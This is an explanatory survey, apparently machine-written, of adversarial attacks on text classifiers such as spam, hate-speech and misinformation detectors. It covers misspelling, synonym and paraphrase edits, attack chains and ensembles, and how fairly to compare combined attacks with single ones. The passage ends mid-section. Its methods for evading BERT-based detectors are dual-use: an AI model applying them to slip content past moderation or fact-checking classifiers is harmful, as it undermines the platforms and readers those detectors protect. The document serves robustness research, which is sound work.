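# Combined and single adversarial attacks on text classifiers

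## What does it mean to combine attacks on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, social media companies use them to find hate speech, and researchers use them to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier gives each text one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. An adversarial attack edits the text slightly so that the label changes, even though a human reader would still choose the original one. Some attacks misspell words, and others swap in synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built algorithms that search for the most damaging edits automatically.

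Researchers use the word "combine" for procedures that have little in common. The procedure determines how much an attacker gains from being able to use several of these methods instead of only the strongest, and whether there is any gain at all under equal limits.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper about an open-source library for running attacks, gives an example of one. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with a score of 99%. TextFooler, an algorithm that replaces words with near-synonyms, changes "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier then labels the sentence as negative with a score of 100%.

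The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, write the victim as a function f, the original text as x and the edited text as x′. The edited text is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x), if x′ stays close to x, and if people would still give x′ the same label as x. Changing "Perfect" to "Dreadful" would change the classifier's label, but people would change their label too, so the edit wouldn't reveal a weakness in the classifier. A program can check the classifier's label but not the human one, so attack algorithms rely on a substitute, usually a similarity score between the two texts that has to exceed a threshold. The TextAttack library's introduction to the field, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP stands for natural language processing), distinguishes between edited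 texts that look almost the same as the original, as with a typo, and those that mean almost the same, as with a paraphrase.

### Kinds of edit

Researchers usually sort edits by the size of the unit that changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) divides them into character, word and sentence levels. Each level includes several perturbation strategies, which are kinds of edit such as misspelling or synonym replacement.

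A character-level edit adds, deletes or swaps letters, as in "Perfcet performance by the actor". People easily read past these misspellings, but a classifier may have no useful representation of the misspelt word. Spellcheckers can undo many of these edits before the text reaches the classifier.

Most published attacks edit words. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) selected nine algorithms for a competition in attacking misinformation classifiers, and seven of them work on words. These algorithms differ mainly in where they get substitute words. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. TextFooler looks for neighbours in a word embedding, a numerical map that places words of similar use close together. BERT-Attack blanks out a word and has a language model fill the gap using the surrounding text. The resulting sentences are fluent, but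 the new word isn't necessarily a synonym, since "perfect" and "poor" fit the same gap equally well.

At the sentence level, an attacker rephrases, adds or deletes whole sentences. The paraphrasing model SCPN rewrites the entire text and might turn the example into "The actor's performance was perfect". Alsmadi and colleagues note that such rewrites take longer to generate than edits to letters or words.

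None of these edits requires a careful choice of where to apply it. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a benchmark of ten low-level edits, sets a probability p and aims to alter that share of the tokens (roughly, the words) in every text, without using the classifier to determine which ones matter. An attack algorithm adds a procedure for choosing which tokens to alter.

### The parts of an attack algorithm

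Morris and colleagues break every attack algorithm into four components. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. Constraints rule out unacceptable edits, for example by limiting the number of changed words, setting a minimum similarity score, or requiring that nouns be replaced with nouns. The transformation generates candidate edits, and the search method tries them on the victim classifier and selects among them.

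TextFooler shows how the components fit together. Its transformation proposes nearby words from the embedding, and its constraints check the distance between the old and new word, the part of speech and the similarity of the whole sentence. Its search first ranks the words by how far the correct label's score falls when each is deleted on its own. For "Perfect performance by the actor", this takes five trials, and "Perfect" presumably ranks first. The algorithm then works down the ranking, replacing each word with the permitted substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

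Other search methods try more possible edits but need more outputs from the victim classifier. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts, recombines the most promising ones and repeats. Lewoniewski and colleagues reprint figures from an earlier benchmark in which the victim was a BERT classifier of biased news. The genetic search needed about 2,714 outputs from the victim per text, BERT-Attack about 648, and SCPN about 12. The attacker's query budget is a cap on this number.

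*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines an attack's search space as all the edited texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. When a combined attack adds another kind of edit, this space grows and still contains every adversarial example it had before. But the search may miss those examples, because the same query budget has to cover more candidates.

### What the attacker can observe

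Attackers also differ in what they learn from the victim model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts them into four classes, which have different names in other papers.

| The attacker receives | Usual names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, and hence its gradients | white-box, gradient-based | HotFlip |
| A score for every label | score-based, soft-label | TextFooler |
| Only the winning label | decision-based, hard-label | LeapAttack |
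| No feedback while composing the edit | blind | SCPN |

A gradient measures how the model's error would change if the input changed very slightly. Gradients are awkward to use on text because one word can't be changed into another in tiny steps. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoided this problem by optimising a matrix of continuous values that describes a distribution of edited texts, rather than a single text.

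The level at which an attacker edits text is separate from the attacker's access to the classifier. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) compares attackers who all rewrite sentences, some blindly, some using labels and some using scores. Access still limits how attacks can be combined. An attacker who sees scores can tell that a misspelling has lowered the correct label's score from 99% to 60%, and can build on it. If only labels are available, the attacker sees no change and has to find another way to compare the misspelling with a synonym.

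### Three ways of combining

Suppose a classifier is more robust than the one in the TextAttack example and still labels "Spotless performance by the actor" as positive. An attacker with a misspelling method, a synonym method and a paraphrasing method could combine them in three ways.

In a fallback chain, the attacker runs complete algorithms in turn, each on the original text, until one succeeds. For example, the original text might be "Perfect performance by the actor", which the classifier labels positive. A misspelling method produces "Perfcet performance by the actor", but the label stays positive, so the attacker discards this version. A synonym method starts again from the original and produces "Spotless performance by the actor", which also fails. A paraphraser then rewrites the original as "The actor's performance was perfect", and the label changes to negative. The chain gives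 the attacker several chances to succeed, but the successful text contains only the paraphraser's changes.

Lewoniewski and colleagues built two such chains for the 2024 competition. One ran a modified BERT-Attack, then a genetic algorithm on only the texts where BERT-Attack had failed. The other ran a greedy synonym search and passed its failures to TextFooler. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) define the procedure formally in *OASIS*. A chain is an ordered list of different attack algorithms with one shared query budget B. Each algorithm receives the original text, the correct label and what remains of B. The chain accepts an edited text only if the label has changed, the share of altered words is below a set maximum and the similarity to the original is above a set minimum. Otherwise, it discards the text and moves on.

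Order matters in a chain because the algorithms share a query budget. An algorithm that uses many queries at the front can leave none for a later one that would have worked. If queries were unlimited and each algorithm behaved the same way on every run, the chain would succeed on exactly those texts where at least one member succeeds, whatever the order. Chen and colleagues choose three algorithms out of seven, which gives 210 possible ordered chains, and use a genetic algorithm to pick one chain on a small development set of 100 texts. The genetic algorithm searches over lists of algorithms once, in advance, and does not mix the edits those algorithms make.

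In a stacked perturbation, the attacker applies several kinds of edit to the same text one after another, so that each starts from the output of the last. A synonym swap gives "Spotless performance by the actor", a misspelling turns this into "Spotless perfromance by the actor", and a rewording produces "From the actor, a spotless perfromance", which contains all three edits. The combination might succeed even when each edit would fail by itself. The edits can also interfere with each other. For example, a paraphrasing model may correct the misspelling, and a thesaurus has no entry for a word that the attacker has already garbled. Stacking requires no search, so a blind attacker, who can't see the classifier's output, can do it.

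Descriptions of experiments do not always make clear whether attacks were stacked or tested separately. *Lightweight Stylistic Consistency Profiling* (2026), for example, tests a detector of machine-written text with character swaps and insertions, synonym substitutions and paraphrases, and caps the changes at 20% of the tokens in each sample. This could mean that all three kinds of edit were applied to the same sample under one cap, or that each kind was tested separately, in which case the results would not show how the edits act together.

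The remaining arrangement is a mixed search, in which one search can choose among several kinds of edit at every step. Suppose the victim gives the original sentence a positive score of 99%. The search tries "Perfcet", which lowers the score to 90%, and "Spotless", which lowers it to 70%, so it keeps "Spotless". Replacing "performance" with "showing" then lowers the score to 60%, but misspelling it as "perfromance" lowers it to 45% and changes the label. The result, "Spotless perfromance by the actor", is identical to the halfway stage of the stack, but the mixed search used a misspelling because it lowered the score more than a synonym did at that point. On another text, it might have used only synonyms.

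An early example is *TextBugger* (2018), which has versions for attackers with and without access to the model's internals. It finds the important words and changes each in one of five ways, which Alsmadi and colleagues list as inserting a space, deleting a character, swapping two characters, substituting a look-alike character and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Yangyi Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents MAYA, which also changes units larger than a word. According to *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), MAYA alters single words and also breaks the sentence into phrases to paraphrase, then uses the victim model's confidence scores to choose which version to continue from.

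### Ensembles of classifiers

The phrase "ensemble attack" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Lewoniewski and colleagues call their fallback chains a special case of ensemble learning, which combines several algorithms to try to outperform each one alone. More often, the ensemble is a set of classifiers. An attacker who cannot query the victim model looks for an edited text that misleads several substitute models at once, hoping that it will mislead the victim too.

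*Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (2022) used TextFooler on film reviews to make adversarial examples that deceive several models simultaneously. These examples succeeded against an unknown model in 71.64% of cases. Examples made against a single model succeeded less often, in 19.01% of cases for those made against a word-based convolutional network (WordCNN), 24.29% for a recurrent network (WordLSTM) and 44.96% for BERT. The gain of almost 27 percentage points over the BERT examples comes from using more classifiers to make the examples. Every example was made with TextFooler, so the result is not evidence that several attacks work better than one.

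The figures are also dated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, describe the success rate of the ensemble TextFooler as low. They blame the way it ranks words, because deleting a word changes the meaning of the remaining text and so distorts the estimate of the word's importance. Their method gives the substitute models varying weights and produces several candidate texts. They count the attack as successful if any submitted candidate changes the victim's label. In that respect it resembles a fallback chain, except that one algorithm makes all the attempts.

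Defenders also use ensembles. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) discusses systems that pool the predictions of several classifiers to make attacks harder, and identifies the weak point of these systems as texts that deceive several models at once.

### What counts as a single attack

Comparing combined attacks with single ones requires a way to count attacks, and usually each named attack counts as one. CLARE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a single entry in TextAttack's list of ready-made attacks, but it uses three operations. It can replace a word ("fantastic" becomes "amazing"), insert one ("I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend") or merge two neighbouring words into one ("New York" becomes "York"). In each case, it puts a blank in the text and uses a language model to fill it.

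CLARE thus has up to 3n possible actions for a text of n words. At each position it keeps the action that most reduces the score of the correct label, then applies these actions in order of strength until the label changes or it reaches a fixed number of steps. It allows only one action per position, so it cannot merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace that with "Boston". Li and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as comparable to a CLARE that can only replace. CLARE is a single attack if we count algorithms, but a mixed search over three kinds of edit if we count those. It is also a single attack if we count levels, since all three edits concern words.

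TextBugger is even harder to classify. Alsmadi and colleagues introduce it among the character-level attacks, *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) lists it as a word-level approach, and Chen and colleagues cite it as an early attack that works on both levels, which fits its five modifications best. Even the modified BERT-Attack, the first attack in Lewoniewski and colleagues' chain, escalates in steps. It changes the most important word, and if the label doesn't change, it tries two words, then three, with a longer list of substitutes as it goes on.

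Surveys call attacks that mix character, word and sentence edits "multi-level attacks". Alsmadi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such attacks were "largely considered unexplored". This was fair, since few papers had studied the mixture itself, although TextBugger was three years old by then and the MAYA paper had appeared the month before. The term has not become much more precise since. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists HotFlip in a separate category for multi-level attacks, but describes it as an algorithm that swaps characters. An attack that does mix levels could still be either a stack or a mixed search, and the two need different experiments. A stack has to be compared with each of its edits alone, and a mixed search with the same search limited to fewer kinds of edit.

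## How can a combined attack be compared fairly with the best single one?

A published success rate depends on the limits set on the attacker as well as on the attack. Combined attacks usually get more attempts at each text than single ones, and some may also be allowed to change more words or face a looser similarity check. A fair comparison uses the same limits and the same definition of success for both.

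### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correctly classified texts whose predicted label the attack changes. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) calculates it as successes divided by successes plus failures, skipping texts that the victim classifier mislabeled before any edit. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) points out that including those texts would distort the result with a weak classifier's existing errors.

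Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. It equals the original accuracy multiplied by 1 − ASR (attack success rate). If a classifier labels 200 of 250 texts correctly, its original accuracy is 80%. An attack that flips the label on 100 of those 200 has an ASR of 50% and leaves an accuracy of 40%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports accuracy before and after the attack, the share of words changed, the similarity between the original and altered texts, and the number of queries.

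ASR and accuracy under attack always give the same ranking of attacks on the same victim and texts, but they can rank victims differently. For example, a classifier with an original accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 50% keeps an accuracy of 47.5%, while one with an original accuracy of 80% and an ASR of 45% keeps only 44%.

### The combined success rate and its bounds

The combined success rate, U, is the share of texts on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. Suppose attack A flips 100 of 200 correctly classified texts, attack B flips 60, and 45 texts appear in both groups.

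| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 55 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 |

At least one attack succeeds on 45 + 55 + 15 = 115 texts, so U is 57.5%. The best single attack, A, reaches 50%, so adding B gains 7.5 percentage points before any correction for the extra queries.

The separate success rates would not have been enough to calculate this. If pᵢ is the ASR of attack i, they only establish that

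max pᵢ ≤ U ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

U can't be lower than the best single rate because every text that the best attack flips also counts towards U. It can't exceed the sum of the single rates because that sum counts every text in U at least once. In the example, U had to be between 50% and 80%. It would have been 50% if A had flipped every text that B flipped, and 80% if they had never flipped the same text.

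A useful reference point between these bounds is the rate that would result if the attacks succeeded independently of each other:

U = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If the two attacks succeeded independently, their combined success rate would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. B would then flip 30 of the 100 texts that A missed, but it flipped only 15. Successes often overlap because some texts are easy for any attack to flip, such as a lukewarm review that the classifier barely labels as positive.

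In principle, U can be much higher than the best single rate. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes n attacks that each fool the classifier on a different one of n texts. The best single attack then has a success rate of 1/n, but the combined rate is 100%. He recommends taking the maximum for each example before averaging, which he calls attack bundling. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends reporting per-example results, but notes that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example worst case. Both works come from research dominated by images, so neither establishes how much text attacks overlap.

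Low success rates alone can make it rare for several attacks to succeed on the same text, so rare overlap doesn't show that the attacks complement each other. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of successful attacks on text classifiers, includes twelve attack methods, and it was rare for more than three to succeed on the same IMDB film review. If twelve unrelated attacks each succeeded on 10% of texts, more than three would succeed together on only about 2.6% of them. The observed overlap therefore has to be compared with what independent attacks would produce.

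### Average and maximum ensembles

Older work on security software used different terms. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and Twitter spam, and distinguished between average and maximum ensemble attacks. In both, each of n attacks produces a change δᵢ to the numerical features that describe an input. An average ensemble combines these changes into one, (1/n)Σwᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of attack i. A maximum ensemble applies only the change that best serves the attacker's objective. Zhang and colleagues added an adaptive version that tunes the weights to the detector being attacked.

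An average ensemble can do worse than each of its members. Suppose a detector changes its classification if either of two features moves by 10 units. One attack moves the first feature by 10, and another moves the second by 10, so both succeed alone. With both weights set to 1, the average ensemble moves each feature by only 5 and fails.

This kind of averaging doesn't work for edited words, because there is no text halfway between "Spotless performance" and "Perfcet performance". Attackers can still use a maximum ensemble, which runs every attack on a text and keeps the best result. If the objective is to change the label, U is the ensemble's success rate. Zhang and colleagues also defined a defender's version of this measure, the share of samples that withstand every attack. In the example with attacks A and B, that share is 85 out of 200, or 42.5%.

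The mean ASR of A and B is 40%, which is what an attacker would achieve by picking one of the two at random for each text. This mean can never exceed the best single rate, so a combined attack that beats it may still be worse than the strongest single attack.

### Equal queries

U can't fall below the best single rate, so a higher rate for the ensemble is not a finding by itself. Adding an attack that flips just one new text raises U, however many queries that attack needed. The guarantee holds only because each member keeps its full query budget. If the members share the budget that the single attack gets, the combined attack can do worse than the single one.

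Success rates measured at several budgets show how this could happen. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews with two algorithms that had access to its scores.

| Query budget per text | TextBugger's ASR | TextFooler's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.57% | 13.69% |
| 100 | 58.92% | 51.87% |
| 150 | 63.28% | 73.24% |

TextBugger is the best single attack at 50 and 100 queries, and TextFooler is the best at 150. Suppose an attacker with 150 queries gives 100 to TextBugger and 50 to TextFooler. The upper bound on the share of texts the pair can flip is then 58.92% + 13.69% = 72.61%, which is below the 73.24% that TextFooler flips alone with all 150. If TextFooler gets 100 queries and TextBugger 50, the upper bound rises to 84.44%, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the pair beats 73.24%. A real fallback chain could do somewhat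 better than either fixed split, because the second algorithm can also use any queries the first has left over.

The best single attack therefore has to be identified at the budget used for the comparison. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) varied the budget from 0 to 2,500 queries while holding the search space constant. At 1,000 queries, its search method found at least 200 more adversarial examples than the best alternative on 500 IMDB test reviews. Comparing results across budgets shows whether a method's advantage exists only at a budget that happens to suit it.

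Papers also count queries in different ways. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* averages them over successful attacks only. This would leave out many of the queries made by a fallback chain, which can make hundreds on a text and still fail. The count also has to include the queries that earlier members made on a text before a later one succeeded. Guo and colleagues include even the queries that their label-only attacks need to find a starting point. Queries that an attacker makes in advance, for example to choose the members of a chain, should be reported separately.

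*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compares attacks that used similar numbers of queries. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, an attack built on a fine-tuned model had a success rate of 85.5% with an average of 48 queries, against 67.7% with 52 for an established attack under the same constraints. The more successful attack used fewer queries on average, so extra queries are unlikely to explain the gap. Matching averages is a weaker control than capping the queries per text, because an attack with a low average can still use thousands of queries on a few difficult texts.

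The combined attack and the single one should also receive the same kind of output, either scores or labels, because equal query counts don't make up for unequal access. In some settings, a fallback chain isn't possible. Goodfellow mentions services that ban accounts for testing several attacks, and classifiers with random outputs, where an edited text that succeeded in a trial may fail when the attacker submits it again.

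### Equal edits and equal checks

The comparison also needs a common limit on the perturbation rate, the share of words in a text that the attack changes. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 50 queries per text, LeapAttack flipped the classifier's prediction for 90.66% of the film reviews and TextBugger for only 32.57%, even though LeapAttack used labels and no scores. By success rate alone, LeapAttack looks almost three times as effective, but it changed 23.63% of the words on average, compared with 10.16% for TextBugger.

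In a fallback chain, the limit on edits applies to each attempt, because every attempt starts from the original text. In a stacked perturbation, it has to apply to the final text. If an attacker misspells 10% of the words and replaces another 10% with synonyms, the result should be compared with misspelling 20% or replacing 20%. Otherwise, the stack may do more damage simply because it contains more edits. Even this comparison is imperfect when the edits differ in kind. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates the degree of perturbation differently for different kinds of edit. There is no obvious way to equate a swapped letter with a rewritten clause.

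For the same reason, all the attacks should use the same validity checks. If attack A requires a similarity score of at least 0.9 and attack B only 0.7, the combined attack benefits from B's looser threshold, and some of its additional successes may be texts that A also found but had to reject. More attempts also make it more likely that a text with a changed meaning passes an automatic check, and human readers reject many texts that such checks accept.

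Using a single threshold for every attack has drawbacks, however. Chen and colleagues argue that a similarity or fluency filter may discard text with typos that people can easily read, while their human annotators often found invalid examples among more fluent attacks. One possible solution is to choose a suitable check for each kind of edit and use the same check whether the edit occurs alone or in a combination. The final text of a combined attack should pass the checks for every kind of edit it contains.

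### Repeated runs of the best single attack

A chain of three algorithms gives the attacker three attempts, so some of its advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than the variety of algorithms. Comparing the chain with three runs of the best single attack, each with different random choices, separates these two effects. Goodfellow treats n random restarts of one algorithm as a bundle of n attacks. In an experiment on a handwritten-digit classifier, he bundled a gradient-based attack that needs little computation, one that needs more, and random noise. The bundle was only slightly stronger than the more computationally demanding attack alone, but it grew stronger when each attack had several restarts.

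The number of attempts can matter a great deal for text. Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 edited versions of each text for every degree of perturbation. In one test at a degree of 0.1, with rule-based edits made without feedback from the victim, a classifier based on RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) labelled 84.5% of the versions correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 13.5% of the texts. The second figure, from the same versions, is much lower because a single error among a text's versions is enough to exclude that text.

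The test also shows why repeated attempts on a text shouldn't be treated as independent. If every version had an independent 15.5% chance of misleading the classifier, practically no text would have survived 100 of them. The 13.5% that survived must be harder than average to attack with these edits.

Some algorithms make no random choices, so a second run would reproduce the first. A greedy synonym search, for example, can instead be given the whole query budget of the combined attack and a longer list of substitutes. Lewoniewski and colleagues did something similar with BERT-Attack before building their chains, doubling the number of substitutes per word from 36 to 72 and lowering a threshold for acceptable substitutes from 0.3 to 0.2. Against a BERT classifier of propaganda, the success rate rose from 0.69 to 0.80, and the number of queries per text rose from about 80 to 114. BERT-Attack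 thus gained 11 percentage points without being combined with another algorithm, although the looser threshold means that the larger search was not the only cause.

This baseline also makes failures easier to interpret. When an attack fails, the search has found no adversarial example, but one may still exist. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting failed attacks with the search procedure used.

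### Choosing the attacks on separate data

If researchers use the test texts to choose the best single attack and the attacks in the combination, the chosen attacks will look better than they are, because their high scores are partly luck. With 100 texts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of a measured rate is 5 percentage points, so the highest of many such measurements will probably be several points too high.

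Choosing both the single attack and the combination by their results on the test texts usually favors the combination, because there are more combinations to choose from. With seven algorithms, as in *OASIS*, there are seven single attacks but 210 ordered chains of three. Choosing only the single attack this way would make the chain look worse. Researchers can avoid both biases by choosing the single attack and the chain on development texts, then running each once on new texts.

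Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, apply most of these controls to image classifiers. The attacks in an ensemble share one query budget, and a greedy procedure repeatedly assigns queries to the attack that improves the result most per additional query. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because more would rarely improve the result. The researchers then test the chosen ensembles on 13 defended classifiers not used in the selection.

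The selected ensembles match or beat AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, on 8 of the 13 classifiers with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000, when the size of an edit is measured by adding up the changes to all the pixels. This is evidence that the choice of members and the division of queries matter. But AutoAttack is also an ensemble, so the result does not measure the gain over the best single attack. The attacks also use image gradients, which have no direct equivalent for words.

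### Paired comparison on the same texts

The combined attack and the best single attack should run on the same texts, and their results should be paired by text. Suppose a fallback chain and the best single attack each get 150 queries per text on 200 texts. Both succeed on 95 texts, only the chain succeeds on 20, only the single attack succeeds on 8, and both fail on 77. The chain's ASR is 57.5% and the single attack's is 51.5%, a gain of 6 percentage points.

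Only the 28 texts with different outcomes are evidence of which attack is better. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time (McNemar's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1 to 11 points. Treating the results as two independent samples of 200 texts would widen the interval to about −4 to 16 points, because differences in difficulty between texts would then count as noise.

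The test is meaningless for the raw combined rate U, because the combination includes A and so always succeeds on every text where A does. In the earlier example, the combination succeeded on 15 texts where A failed, and there were no texts where only A succeeded.

### The interaction term for stacked perturbations

The bounds on U do not apply to a stacked perturbation. A stack can do less damage than its strongest edit alone if its edits interfere with each other, or more than the sum of the damage each edit does alone if some edits succeed only together.

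To measure this, researchers can compare the accuracy losses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, define an interaction term:

interaction = (loss A + loss B) − loss AB.

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% on unedited texts, 80% on misspelt ones and 75% on texts with synonyms. The separate losses are 10 and 15 points, which add up to 25. If accuracy falls to 68% when both edits are present, the combined loss is 22 points and the interaction term is 25 − 22 = 3 points. A positive term means that the edits together do less damage than the sum of their separate effects, zero means that they do exactly that much, and a negative term means that they do more. The combined attack here still does 7 points more damage than synonyms alone.

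For a fallback chain, the same subtraction measures overlap. In the example with A and B, 50% + 30% − 57.5% = 22.5%, which is the 45 of 200 texts that both attacks flipped. An overlap can't be negative, so a fallback chain can't show reinforcement, which can appear only when one text contains both edits.

The interaction term becomes misleading when accuracy approaches a floor. Suppose a classifier with two equally common categories has an original accuracy of 90%. Misspellings alone reduce its accuracy to 60%, and synonyms alone to 65%, so the losses add up to 55 points. But edits made without feedback from the classifier can do little more than force it to guess, and guesses are right about 50% of the time. The combined loss therefore stops at about 40 points, which makes the interaction term about 15. Because the combined loss could hardly have been larger, this term doesn't show that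 the edits add little to each other.

An attacker who uses the classifier to search for errors can push accuracy far below 50%, so the floor for such attacks is 0%. With either floor, milder edits avoid the problem if the separate losses add up to less than the distance to the floor. The combined loss can also fall short of the sum before accuracy reaches the floor. Liu and colleagues measured losses of 20.6 and 19.1 points separately and 26.9 points together for a language model that was still well above chance.

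### The BODEGA score

ASR gives the same credit to an edited text that is nearly identical to the original and to one that barely resembles it, as long as both pass the validity check. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, wanted to avoid a fixed threshold because they saw no reliable way to decide how many words of a news story can change before it loses its credibility. Their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, BODEGA, instead gives each edited text a score:

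BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Label change is 1 if the victim's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text, where edits are the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "Perfect performance by the actor" into "Perfcet performance by the actor" takes two replacements in 32 characters, so the character similarity is about 0.94. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.9 and the label changed, the BODEGA score would be about 0.84. The final result is the average score over all texts, including failed attacks, which score 0.

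The BODEGA score can therefore reverse a ranking by ASR. Suppose attack A flips 90 of 100 texts and its successful edits average a score of 0.5, while attack B flips 70 with an average of 0.8. A has the higher ASR, but B has the higher BODEGA score, at 0.56 compared with 0.45.

Lewoniewski and colleagues attacked a BERT fact-checking classifier with two fallback chains, and the chain with the higher success score had the lower BODEGA score. The modified BERT-Attack followed by a genetic algorithm had a success score of 0.97 and a BODEGA score of 0.66. The greedy synonym search followed by TextFooler had scores of 0.94 and 0.74. (These success scores count label changes among all the texts, including those that the classifier originally got wrong, so they are not quite ASRs.) Neither result accounts for the number of queries. Przybyła and colleagues record the number but set no limit, and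 Lewoniewski and colleagues report no query counts for the second chain.

Paraphrases get especially low BODEGA scores. SCPN changed the fact-checking classifier's decision in 90% of cases but scored only 0.09, because its semantic similarity (0.29) and character similarity (0.31) were both low. Even a paraphrase that preserved the meaning perfectly would lose points for changing the wording.

The order of attacks in a fallback chain therefore matters even with unlimited queries. If SCPN ran first and the standard BERT-Attack tried the remaining 10% of texts, the chain's BODEGA score could not exceed 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, although BERT-Attack alone scores 0.53. With BERT-Attack first, the chain would flip the same texts and score at least 0.53.

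## Does trying several attacks in turn succeed more often than the best one?

Trying several attacks in turn usually changes the classifier's label for somewhat more texts than the strongest single attack does. In a 2026 experiment that gave both the same number of queries, the median gain was about 3 percentage points. Larger gains come from experiments that changed the attacks while combining them or let the combination use more queries.

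### Two chains built by hand

Lewoniewski and colleagues built their chains for a 2024 competition in which teams tried to fool classifiers on five misinformation tasks. The tasks were to recognise biased news, propaganda and rumours on Twitter, and to check general and COVID-19 claims against evidence. The organisers supplied one classifier based on BERT and one based on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. They held back a third, based on RoBERTa, until the test phase.

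The first chain starts with a version of BERT-Attack that the team revised twice. The first revision lengthened the list of substitutes and loosened the threshold, as described above. The second changed how the algorithm ranks words. Standard BERT-Attack blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's scores change. The revised version tries 36 substitutes for each word and ranks the words by the largest change any substitute produces. It then replaces up to seven words, and on its last attempt it also allows punctuation marks and digits as substitutes. If this fails, a genetic algorithm starts again from the original text with a population of 40 edited texts, twice the usual number.

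On fact checking, the success score rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with the BERT classifier, from 0.89 to 1.00 with the BiLSTM and from 0.84 to 1.00 with RoBERTa. The lower figures are for BERT-Attack after its first revision. The higher figures reflect the combined effect of the new ranking, the longer sequence of attempts and the genetic algorithm. Lewoniewski and colleagues give no success score for the twice-revised BERT-Attack without the genetic algorithm, so the 19-point gain with BERT can't be attributed to combining attacks.

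Even the starting figure of 0.78 is doubtful. For the BERT fact checker, the standard and once-revised versions of BERT-Attack have identical results on all five measures, including an average of 145.93 queries per text. In the other 14 pairings of task and classifier, the revised version used more queries and succeeded more often. The identical results look like a copying error, and the true starting figure was probably a few points higher.

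Much of the gain could still come from combining the two algorithms. On this task, standard BERT-Attack had a success score of 0.77 and the standard genetic algorithm 0.79. If their failures were independent, running one after the other would score 1 − 0.23 × 0.21, or about 0.95, without any revisions. The score would stay close to 0.79 if they failed mostly on the same texts, and the published averages are compatible with both possibilities.

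The second chain, a greedy synonym search followed by TextFooler, has the same problem. Against the BERT and BiLSTM classifiers, it had a higher success score than the best of eight standard attacks in 8 of 10 cases. The largest difference was on rumour detection with BERT, where the chain scored 0.78 and the best standard attack 0.46. However, the greedy search was not one of the eight, and there are no results for it alone, so it may have produced nearly all of the improvement.

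CLARE alone did better than this chain. The team ran it on three tasks against three classifiers, and its success score was higher than the chain's in all nine cases. On fact checking with BERT, for example, CLARE had a success score of 1.00 and a BODEGA score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 and 0.74 for the chain. CLARE was too slow to run on biased news and rumours. Its results were closer to those of the chain of BERT-Attack and the genetic algorithm. On fact checking, CLARE succeeded more often than that chain against BERT (1.00 versus 0.97), equally often against RoBERTa, and slightly less often against the BiLSTM (0.98 versus 1.00).

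Lewoniewski and colleagues don't report query counts for CLARE or the second chain, so it isn't clear which needed fewer. All the success scores include edits that changed the meaning of the text, and a manual check found that such edits were common. The competition does show that a chain can beat many single attacks and still lose to one that its builders left out.

### Choosing a chain by search

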